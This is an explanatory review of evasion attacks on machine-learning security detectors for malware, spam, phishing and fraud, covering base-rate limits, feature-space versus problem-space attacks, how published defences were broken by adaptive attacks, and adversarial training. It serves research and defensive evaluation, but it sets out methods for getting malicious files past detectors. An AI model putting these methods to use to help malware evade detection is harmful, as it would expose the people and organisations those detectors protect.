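# Why learned security detectors still lack a reliable defence against evasion, and what attackers gain from evading them

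## How learned detectors work and what an attacker can change

Security companies, mail providers and banks check enormous amounts of data for malware (programs that steal, spy or extort), spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), network break-ins and fraudulent payments. They now use detectors for much of this work. A detector is a classifier trained on past examples. It gives each new item a score and flags the item as malicious when the score reaches a set threshold.

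When a detector catches a malicious file, the attacker can alter the file until the detector passes it. This is an evasion attack if the altered file still does its harm. Researchers have proposed many defences over more than twenty years, but few work against an attacker who knows about them. This is largely because of what a detector measures and how much an attacker can change.

### One file, from bytes to verdict

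Older antivirus products relied on signatures, patterns that analysts had extracted from known malware. Signatures need constant updating and generalise poorly to files that nobody has analysed yet. A learned detector is meant to classify those files better. In *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, He, Mao and colleagues (2025) divide the development and use of a detector into four stages: collecting a dataset of malicious and benign files, extracting features from them, training a model on the features and deploying it.

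*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presents a public dataset of features, or measurements, extracted from 1.1 million Windows files. The paper prints the record of one file, which is 33,334 bytes long and first appeared in January 2017. The file imports 41 functions from other software libraries and has no digital signature. Its main code section is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of about 6.4 bits per byte, out of a possible 8. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compressed or encrypted code comes close to the maximum. The file contains 170 readable strings, none of them a web address, a file path or a Windows registry key. The dataset does not label this file as malicious or benign, so a detector would have to classify it from these measurements alone.

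A short program then turns the record into a list of numbers with a fixed length. File size and entropy are already numbers. Function names are harder to convert, because one file may import three functions and another three thousand. Anderson and Roth use the hashing trick, in which a fixed formula assigns every possible function name to one of 1,024 slots and the list records what landed in each slot. Another 256 entries record how often each byte value occurs in the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version of the format, which turns a Windows file into a list of 2,568 numbers. These numbers are the file's features, and the set of all possible lists is the feature space.

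None of this requires running the file, so it is called static analysis. Dynamic analysis runs the file in isolation and records its behaviour. That takes more time and computing power, so most detectors in the survey by He and colleagues are static.

Joyce and colleagues use gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a file's features, such as whether the entropy is above some value or a particular slot is empty, and outputs a small positive or negative number. Training runs for 500 rounds and adds trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. The score is the sum of the trees' outputs, converted to a value between 0 and 1.

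The threshold turns the score into a decision. Anderson and Roth report a threshold of 0.871 for the original EMBER model, so the system treats a file that scores 0.90 as malicious and lets through a file that scores 0.85. At that threshold, the model flagged more than 92.99% of the malicious test files and less than 0.1% of the benign ones. These are good results, but Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy, since they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had already labelled it malicious. Researchers still attack EMBER models. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for example, uses a classifier trained on the 2018 edition of the dataset.

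Detectors in other settings also compute a score and apply a threshold, but they use different measurements. A spam filter may count words, and a phishing detector may examine the sender and the links. An intrusion detector uses the sizes and timings of connections, and a fraud detector uses the amount and place of a payment and the customer's history. How much an attacker can change differs a good deal between these settings.

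### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

Flagging every file that scores above 0.5 would catch malicious files that attackers have pushed from 0.95 down to 0.6, but it would also flag the benign files that occasionally score 0.6. Because benign files are far more common, even a small fraction of them can produce many false alarms.

If a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of the malicious files will find 950. If its false positive rate, the share of benign files it wrongly flags, is 1%, it will also raise 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 benign files, and only about 9% of its alerts will be correct. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will raise 999 false alarms, and only about 49% of its alerts will be correct.

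In symbols, if p is the share of items that are malicious, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. People tend to forget p when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) brought the point into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson worried that the single security officer handling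 the alarms, who also had other duties, would soon learn to ignore them.

These figures depend heavily on the base rate, which has no single correct value. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite a ratio of 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network, far lower than the 999 to 1 in the example above. At 80 to 1, a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate would be right in about 54% of its alerts. Vendors evidently want better than that. According to Nguyen and colleagues, production systems aim for a false positive rate of 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less, because false alarms take up analysts' time and interrupt people's work.

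Real detectors miss more malware when they are set to meet such targets, although the example kept the catch rate fixed at 95%. The EMBER model caught over 98.2% of malicious files at a 1% false positive rate and over 92.99% at 0.1%. In the company with a million files, the stricter setting would let through about 52 more malicious files and spare the staff 8,991 false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, Nguyen and colleagues reported that earlier methods caught 69% of the malware in a dataset of 20 million files from the security firm Sophos, and that their best group of models caught 80%. So between a fifth and a third of the malware passes at the setting vendors would like to use, even when nobody has designed an attack against that particular model.

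Published catch rates may also overstate how well detectors work. Researchers commonly choose the threshold using the same test files they report results on, whereas a company has to set its threshold before the files it will scan arrive. Nguyen and colleagues found that this practice could skew the reported catch rate by 35% or more in relative terms.

Joyce and colleagues tested a learned detector on 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning site, had initially passed. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when it was scanned again a month or more later. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on ordinary test files and 0.572 when these hard files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop comes from the mix of files. The ordinary test set is half malicious, while the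 hard one has 48 benign files for every malicious one, which lowers the score even if the malware is no harder to detect. But the detector scored 0.899 on another test in the same paper with an even higher proportion of benign files, which paired the same 303,000 benign files with 2,709 malicious ones from families absent from training. Most of the drop to 0.572 therefore seems to come from the hard files themselves.

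### What counts as an evasion

The formal study of evasion is usually traced to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). Nearly all data-mining methods of the time assumed that the data would look the same whether or not anyone was mining it. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spammers, intruders and fraudsters change what they send to evade the classifier, so its accuracy can fall quickly once it is in use. They modelled this as a game between classifier and adversary, in which the adversary knows the classifier perfectly.

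Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that last assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker has to find out. For linear classifiers, which score an item by a weighted sum of its features, they gave efficient ways to learn enough for an attack and tried them on real spam data. They also gave evasion a price. In the simplest version, Lowd and Meek assign each feature a cost per unit of change, and the cost of an altered message is the total over all its features:

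a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message that the attacker would have liked to send and aᵢ is the cost of moving feature i by one unit.

A made-up spam filter shows how the penalty an attacker incurs for each change affects which changes they make. Suppose the filter blocks messages that score 3 or more, and the spammer's message scores 5. Deleting a sales word lowers the score by 1.5 but weakens the pitch, a penalty of 2. Adding an innocuous word lowers the score by only 0.5, but the penalty is 0.1. Two deletions would get the message through with a total penalty of 4, but the spammer adds five words instead because the total is only 0.5. Real spammers both disguise typical spam words and insert words typical of legitimate mail.

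Put generally, let z be a malicious item, φ(z) its features, s the detector's score and τ the threshold. Let A(z) be the set of items that the attacker is able to make out of z, and c(z, z′) the cost of turning z into z′. An evasion attack looks for the z′ in A(z) that

minimises c(z, z′), subject to s(φ(z′)) < τ and z′ still being malicious.

The attacker looks for the easiest allowed change that brings the item's score below the threshold while the item still does harm. Nearly every dispute in the field is about what the attacker is allowed to change, how hard a change is to make, or how to check that the result is still malicious.

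In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) set a maximum distance, d_max, from the original item and looked for the lowest score within it. A sensible attacker aims well below the detection threshold, because an item just under it is caught again as soon as the defender lowers the threshold a little. Earlier attacks had worked on linear classifiers and close relatives. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to attack neural networks and other non-linear models too. They computed which small change to the features would lower the score fastest, made that change, and repeated the process until they reached d_max or the score stopped falling. They used this method to evade detectors of malicious PDF files.

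They also noticed that gradient descent can move an item into regions of the feature space where there was no training data. The model's score there is more or less arbitrary, so an attacker working from an estimate of the detector can't rely on it. They therefore added a term that pulls the altered item towards known benign examples. The item then needs more changes, but it is more likely to get past the real detector.

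An evasion attack does not change the detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to produce a flawed detector, so He and colleagues place poisoning in the first stage, building the dataset. Poisoning requires different access from evasion, and defending against it requires different methods.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has what Biggio and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the detector, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the two options left to an attacker without that access. In a query attack, the attacker submits items to the real detector and uses its answers to adjust the next attempt. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds evasive items against a substitute model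 and sends them to the real detector in the hope that they still work.

An attacker can easily combine these routes. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who knows which features the detector uses and what type of model it is, but has neither its parameters nor its training data. This attacker can collect emails or files from other sources, train a substitute model on them and attack the substitute. If the attacker can also query the real detector, they can label the collected items with its verdicts, so the substitute learns to reproduce the detector's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

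How much access a defender should assume an attacker has is partly an empirical question. White-box access is sometimes realistic even for a commercial product. The file-type classifier in the Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues was open source, with the same parameters as the version in use. An attacker can also obtain a detector that runs on customers' machines by becoming a customer, although extracting the model may take skill.

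In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) argue that most research evaluations should assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows a defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it, and should grant white-box access where possible. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, because the enemy will eventually find out. In more than half of the 30 prominent security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed, the assumptions about the attacker were at least partly inadequate.

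### Changing numbers and changing files

Gradient descent can give an attacker a desired point in the feature space, but that point is only a list of numbers. The attacker still has to turn it into a working item in the problem space, which is made up of real files, messages or traffic. This step is often the hardest part of an attack.

Lowering the import count of the earlier EMBER file from 41 to 12 means changing one number in the feature space, but in the problem space the program probably needs most of those 41 functions and would crash without them. The attacker also can't work backwards from a list of features to a file, because many function names share a slot and many different files have the same byte counts. Some lists correspond to no possible file. Even adding harmless text changes the file size, byte counts and entropy, whether or not the attacker wants that.

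In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues formally define four constraints on a real attack. First, the attacker can use only the transformations that are available, such as adding code without removing any. Second, the altered item must keep its semantics, which for malware means that the malicious function survives. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the researchers rely on a suite of tests instead. Third, the item must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the changes must survive preprocessing, for instance by a tool that removes code that never runs.

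Meeting the constraints alters features that the attacker never meant to touch. If x is the original list of features and δ the change the attacker wants, the file that results has the features

x + δ + η,

where η stands for what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. An inserted function call needs valid arguments and supporting code, and all of that leaves traces. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may push the score either way. An attacker who has found the lowest score that the feature space allows can at best equal it with a real file. This is why many attacks in the problem space proceed by trial and error, changing the file, scoring it and trying again.

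Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a working evasive file can exist only if an evasive list of features exists within the limits set by the constraints. The reverse doesn't hold unless the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real item, which is nearly true for the pixels of an image but generally false for programs. A researcher who has only altered feature values therefore hasn't shown that anybody could evade the detector. The result is more useful to a defender, because ruling out every evasive list also rules out every evasive file, provided that the limits cover everything an attacker can do.

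The constraints make evasion harder but do not prevent it. In the same paper, Pierazzi and colleagues assumed white-box access to DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector that checks apps for items such as permissions and web addresses. They inserted working slices of code from benign apps into malicious ones, only adding code so that the malicious part stayed intact. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, the method automatically generated thousands of evasive ones, taking a few minutes each on average.

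### Why small changes are the wrong limit

Much of the theory of evasion comes from research on images, where the attacker typically may alter a picture only slightly. The size of the change δ must stay below some small bound ε, whether the researcher counts altered pixels or measures how much each pixel changes. Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why this bound makes sense for images. First, people decide what a picture shows, so if an attacker alters a picture of a cat until people see a dog, the classifier is correct to answer "dog". Second, people often look at the same pictures that the classifier processes, so heavy noise would reveal the attack.

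Neither reason carries over to malware, so the number of changed bytes is no natural limit on the attacker. A file is malicious because of what it does when it runs, regardless of how it looks to a person. A file with 1,000 altered bytes that still steals passwords is still malware, and a file with 100 altered bytes looks no more suspicious than one with 10. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a comment in a web page's code, where any number of bytes can change without affecting what a visitor sees. Malware authors have long produced variants that share hardly any bytes with each other, by encrypting the program or swapping pieces of code for equivalent ones.

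Spam and phishing fall somewhere in between, because the message has to persuade the person who reads it. Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of changed words as a proxy for limiting changes in meaning. In payment fraud, the money must still reach the fraudster.

Counting changed bytes is still useful. Nasr and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of attempted evasions that get past the detector, against the number of bytes changed. They defend this as a rough gauge of difficulty and a way to compare defences, since a detector that fails after a handful of changes is fragile. But malware authors have no reason to stop at 100 changed bytes, and a detector that withstands that many could still fail at 10,000.

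## Why defences fail once attackers adapt to them

A security company trains a detector, sets its threshold and ships it to customers without knowing what attackers will do. The detector then stays the same until the next update, so an attacker can study it and try one change after another against it.

A test of a defence should use attacks designed after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call these adaptive attacks. If the defender then repairs the defence, testing has to start again with attacks that take the repair into account.

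The attacker also has the easier job, because one working attack is enough, while the defender has to rule out all of them. Testing on random inputs does little to show whether the defender has succeeded. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one deliberately.

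Almost no researchers who designed defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and got past every one, although almost all had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. When they contacted the designers, all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

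Much of the detailed evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers report accuracy under attack, which is the share of images a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly. In most of the examples below, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

### Hiding the gradient

An attacker with white-box access usually follows the gradient, the direction of change that lowers the detector's score fastest. Some defences leave the attacker without a usable gradient but do not fix the underlying weakness. Researchers call this gradient masking.

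Suppose a hypothetical detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.950, and the score falls by 0.001 for each harmless string the attacker adds. The defender rounds every score to two decimal places. One added string lowers the underlying score to 0.949, which still rounds to 0.95, so an attacker who tries only tiny changes sees no effect. An attacker who adds 20 strings at once gets 0.93 and can work out how much each string lowers the score. Adding 100 strings lowers it to 0.85, below the EMBER threshold of 0.871. Rounding stops attackers from finding evasive files through tiny changes, but nearly all of those files still evade the detector.

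Tramèr and colleagues found a published defence with much the same flaw. It processed the classifier's outputs with an exponential followed by a logarithm, which cancel out in exact arithmetic but made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that step let them break the defence.

The decision trees in the EMBER model have no useful gradient either, because their output changes in steps. Attackers therefore can't use plain gradient descent against the model, but they can still use trial and error.

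Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how common the mistake was. They examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Each defence's designers claimed, without proof, that it withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to each paper's limits on the attacker.

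They needed only a few techniques. Several defences cleaned up an image before classifying it, using a step g that has no usable gradient. Cleaning is supposed to leave the picture recognisable, so g(x) must be close to x. The attacker can therefore run the whole defence as usual but treat g as if it did nothing when working out the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

An attack that uses an approximate gradient gets each step slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. PixelDefend, for example, passed images through a computation so long that its true gradient was useless. Its reported accuracy under attack was 46%, but this kind of attack reduced it to 9%.

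Other defences changed each image at random, for example by resizing and padding it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over many draws t₁, …, tₙ:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

The paper that proposed the resizing defence had called a broader attack of this sort "computationally impossible". The strongest attack in that paper left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging reduced accuracy to zero.

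Thermometer encoding shows how a designer might have noticed the problem. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which means training on both attacked and ordinary examples, and measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. But a transfer attack, built on a different model, cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker knows the model under attack and should do at least as well, so the white-box attack was evidently failing for some reason other than the strength of the defence. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. With adversarial training alone, accuracy was 47%. The encoding had therefore made the classifier weaker, because the designers had trained it against an attack that could not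 find its real weak points.

Two years later, another group hid the gradient on purpose. Their defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero, so even tiny changes to a picture make the output jump. The designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 small random changes at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

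Athalye and colleagues failed to weaken two defences, both forms of adversarial training that did not hide their gradients. These defences kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack, though with different limits on how much the attacker could change the input. Both figures are modest compared with the accuracy claimed for the defences that failed.

### Adding a second model to spot attacks

Another approach keeps the original detector and adds a second model that looks for signs of evasion. Suppose the malicious file in the made-up example has 50 strings, and the defender has noticed that evasive files tend to contain thousands. The second model flags any file with more than 300. An attacker who doesn't know the limit adds 1,000 strings to be safe and gets caught, but one who knows it adds only 100, for a total of 150, and passes both models.

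In general, the second model gives the attacker one more condition to meet. If f is the main detector's score and g the second model's, the attacker can search for the altered item x′ that minimises

f(x′) + λg(x′),

and adjust the weight λ until both numbers fall below their thresholds. The search is harder than before, but it is the same kind of search.

Tramèr and colleagues examined an image defence of this type. Its designers had noticed that random noise barely changes a classifier's outputs on an ordinary picture but changes them a good deal on an attacked one, and they reported that a test based on this caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the known attacks stood out for two reasons. Some make the smallest possible change, so the picture stays close to the boundary between two classes and noise easily moves it back across. Others push the picture as far past the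 boundary as they can, which makes the classifier abnormally confident, and the test detects that too.

An attacker doesn't have to do either. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until the classifier's outputs for the two matched. The test then caught 17% of attacks. A version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because ten tests raise more false alarms than one, so each has to be more lenient to keep the false positive rate fixed. When the attackers also averaged over noise during the search, the test caught none of the attacks and was more likely to flag an untouched picture than an attacked one.

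Tramèr later gave a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that detecting attacked inputs is in general as hard as classifying them correctly. A designer who can't build a robust security detector therefore can't count on it being easier to build a separate one that flags attacked inputs.

### Testing with weak or borrowed attacks

A defence can also look strong because its designers tested it with a weak attack. One of the 2018 defences switches off parts of the neural network at random, and its designers tested it with an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. On a randomised network, one step based on one random draw gives the attacker very little information. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

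The k-winners-take-all paper used gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and otherwise relied on transfer attacks, which it described as the strongest option for an attacker without white-box access. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy, even if the claim is false.

A subtler problem is that by 2020 many designers were testing new defences with "adaptive" attacks that had broken earlier ones, without asking how those attacks should change. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences using only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. The difference was that they read each paper and its code, guessed which component mattered and targeted it. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, which is why they think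 nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

Defences for language models have fared similarly: adaptive testing of twelve recent ones produced attack success rates above 90% for most of them.

### Eight Android malware detectors under one attack

All three failures appear in a study of malware detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) compared eight detectors on MalScan, a dataset of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. The detectors used 10,000 DREBIN features, each set to 1 if the app has a particular item and 0 if it doesn't.

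DNN, one of the eight, is an ordinary neural network with no defence. KDE, DLA, DNN⁺ and ICNN each add an attack detector to such a network. KDE and DLA look for unusual activity inside the network, DNN⁺ adds an extra output class for suspicious items, and ICNN examines the features with a separate network. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training. PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with an attack detector.

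Gradient attacks change features by fractions, so when features can only be 0 or 1, the tester has to round the result. If an attack proposes raising three features from 0 to 0.4 and the tester rounds at 0.5, all three go back to 0 and the attack is lost. Earlier studies rounded this way or at random. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the proposed changes by size and apply them in full one at a time, stopping as soon as the detector accepts the app. Even on the undefended network, a standard attack succeeded 100% of the time with the new rounding and 49.45% of the time with the better of the two older methods. A tester using the older methods would have concluded that an undefended detector stopped about half the attacks.

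Their own attack, called σ-binary, also keeps the number of changed features low. A plain count of changes has no gradient, so they use a smooth stand-in,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.01, for instance, an untouched feature adds 0 and a fully changed one adds 0.99. The attack minimises this sum together with the scores of the main detector and the attack detector, and runs for up to 10,000 steps.

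Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran σ-binary in two ways. In one, the attacker did not know about the attack detector and tried only to get past the main network. In the other, the attacker adapted to both. The table gives the attack success rates they measured and each detector's false positive rate when nobody was attacking. All figures are percentages, and anything the attack detector flagged counts as caught.

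| Detector | False positive rate | Attacker unaware of attack detector | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 changes | Adaptive, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN (no defence) | 3.13 | n/a | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| KDE | 5.53 | 91.75 | 93.07 | 100 | 100 |
| DLA | 4.28 | 94.17 | 91.20 | 100 | 100 |
| DNN⁺ | 6.22 | 61.37 | 97.45 | 100 | 100 |
| ICNN | 10.63 | 97.91 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
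| AT-rFGSM | 6.45 | n/a | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61 | n/a | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43 | 3.32 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 |

The four detectors whose only defence is an added attack detector did no better than the undefended network. An adaptive attacker evaded them more than 90% of the time with ten or fewer changes, and a typical successful attack changed only four of 10,000 features. All four also raised more false alarms than the undefended network.

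Adversarial training helped against small changes. AT-MaxMA let through 23.32% of attacks with up to ten changes, about a quarter of the rate for the undefended network. The advantage shrank as the attacker made more changes, and it almost disappeared when the number of changes was unlimited.

PAD-SMA is the clearest example of how much a defence's apparent robustness depends on the test. Its designers ran 15 gradient-based attacks against it, with no limit on the changes, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. In the newer study, it stopped nearly all attacks when the attacker was unaware of its attack detector, but let through 94.56% when the attacker adapted to the detector and had no limit on the changes.

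The new attack explains only part of this jump. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran older attacks against PAD-SMA, with more steps, settings tuned to each detector and better rounding where needed. Those attacks succeeded between 36.82% and 79.90% of the time. The two sets of figures come from separate experiments, so they aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap seems to come from using existing attacks more carefully. Mimicry, which uses no gradients and simply makes malware resemble benign apps, succeeded 67.20% of the time.

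The choice of attack can even reverse the ranking of two defences, so a designer who tests with only one attack may be wrongly confident about which is better. One older attack succeeded 32.76% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 69.14% against PAD-SMA, which makes AT-MaxMA look stronger. Another succeeded 92.56% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 79.64% against PAD-SMA, which favours PAD-SMA.

In these feature-space attacks, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed lists of ones and zeros but didn't build altered apps or check that anything still ran. For the reasons Pierazzi and colleagues gave, the success rates don't estimate how often a malware author would evade detection. The results for up to ten changes are probably more worrying than those with no limit, because a few changes are easier to make in a real app. The paper also reports 3,104 malicious test apps, although a 20% test split of this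 dataset would contain only about 2,300. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is unlikely to account for differences as large as these.

The study may overstate how well the detectors resist evasion. Even the plain network wrongly flagged 3.13% of benign apps, about 30 times the 0.1% that Nguyen and colleagues gave as the limit for production systems. At PAD-SMA's rate of 10.43%, the company in the earlier example, with 999,000 benign files, would get about 104,000 false alarms. Reducing these rates would require higher detection thresholds, and attackers would then not have to lower a malicious app's score as much to evade detection.

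### What a sound test requires

Carlini and colleagues begin with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence. The threat model should include an attacker who knows how the defence works, although some researchers object that this assumes too much about real attackers. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't discover it through queries.

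The tester then attacks the whole defence, including any preprocessing and any attack detector, and shapes the attack around it. Since a failed attack may only mean that the tester made a mistake, there are several checks for this:

- Allowing larger changes should raise the attack success rate, and with no limit it should reach 100%.
- Many small steps should work better than one big one.
- An attacker with white-box access should beat an attacker without it.
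- Random search should not find evasions that gradient descent misses.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference, or the tester stopped too early.

In the σ-binary study, the attack succeeded against PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time. An attacker free to change any feature should reach 100%, by copying the features of a benign app that the detector passes. A better attack therefore probably exists, unless restrictions on which features the attack could change explain the gap.

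Testers should also let the attacker choose the best attack for each item. Suppose two attacks each get 60 files out of 100 past a detector, and 30 of those files are the same. Reporting the better attack gives a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who has both can get 90 files through. If e(a, x) is 1 when attack a gets item x past the detector and 0 otherwise, the right figure for n items is

(1/n) Σₓ maxₐ e(a, x), and not maxₐ (1/n) Σₓ e(a, x).

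Detectors are also hard to compare because researchers usually count only attacks on malware that the detector would otherwise have caught. Suppose detector A catches 95 malicious files out of 100 and detector B catches only the 60 most obvious ones. An attacker gets 30 of the 95 past A and 12 of the 60 past B. The attack success rate is 32% for A and 20% for B, so B looks more robust. But A lets through 35 files in total and B lets through 52, once the files they missed without any attack are included. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), a study of detectors that adjust as malware changes, avoids this problem by attacking only files that every detector catches at the same false positive rate. It reports the catch rate on unaltered malware separately.

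Carlini and colleagues also ask designers to publish their code and trained models, so that others can repeat the attack or improve on it, and to report how much the defence reduces performance when nobody is attacking. They warn against using any such list to certify a defence, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences they knew of missed some items.

### NIST's assessment

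Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the same history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Designers tested defences against weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. They name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which checks a model's behaviour by mathematical proof. Each reduces accuracy, requires more computing power, or does both. They write that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate "remains an open problem".

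They single out security as a hard case because detectors there need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. They also complain that the field has no reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared. They want researchers to try to break the defences they propose, and to report robustness and accuracy together so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other. A year later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about systems that handle both images and text, finding no defence that was at once scalable, provably sound and robust in practice.

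Vassilev and colleagues still consider adversarial testing before deployment worthwhile. It can close off many routes of attack, and the rest may take more effort or skill than a would-be attacker has.

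## Training detectors on attacks

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the detector during training and teaches it to flag the evasive files that result. This was the only kind of defence that clearly helped in Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's comparison, and it helped mainly against small changes. The protection depends largely on which attacks the defender uses in training.

### The worst allowed version of each file

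Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how far the detector's scores are from the correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the version of this objective that became standard for adversarial training. Let θ be the detector's parameters, y an item's correct label and L the loss. As before, A(z) is the set of items that the attacker can make out of z, φ computes the features and s is the score. The defender looks for

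min over θ of E [ max over z′ in A(z) of L(s_θ(φ(z′)), y) ],

where E is the average over the training items. The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the allowed version of each item that the detector gets most wrong. The minimum represents the defender, who picks the parameters that do best against those choices. A benign program has no reason to hide, so for benign items A(z) can contain just the original. Some versions also take account of what each change costs the attacker.

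Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.95. A common loss for malicious items is the negative logarithm of the score, which here is 0.05, so ordinary training has almost nothing to correct. The defender searches through the allowed changes and finds that adding harmless strings lowers the score to 0.30, which raises the loss to 1.20. The defender labels this version malicious and adjusts the parameters to raise its score, along with the scores of the other altered files in the batch. The defender repeats the search in the next round because the new parameters may have a different weak point.

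Training a detector on attacks helps because it changes which features the detector relies on. If benign programs in the training data contain more readable strings than malware does, an ordinary detector learns to treat strings as a sign that a file is harmless. But an attacker can add as many strings to malware as they like. A detector that has also trained on malware padded with strings has to give more weight to features that are harder to change, such as the functions the malware needs to do its harm. But strings are useful evidence about unaltered files, so the detector may classify those files less accurately.

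*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes an early, simpler attempt that gave neural networks a little extra training on 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. Some networks became easier to evade again when they received more altered samples, with up to 79% of attacks succeeding, while others improved only with all 250. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied the min-max objective to malware, making the search for evasive versions part of training.

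### What the search leaves out

Nobody can compute the maximum over everything an attacker might do to a program. The defender has a tool that knows a smaller set of changes, D(z), and finds some damaging version z̃ in that set, though not necessarily the worst one. Writing L(z′) for the loss on version z′,

L(z̃) ≤ max over D(z) of L(z′) ≤ max over A(z) of L(z′).

Training a detector on attacks reduces the success rate of the attacks found during training. The attacker's chances depend on the success rate of all the attacks available to them, which can stay high. A more thorough search finds more of the attacks that use the kinds of change already included in training, but the rest can be found only by adding new kinds of change.

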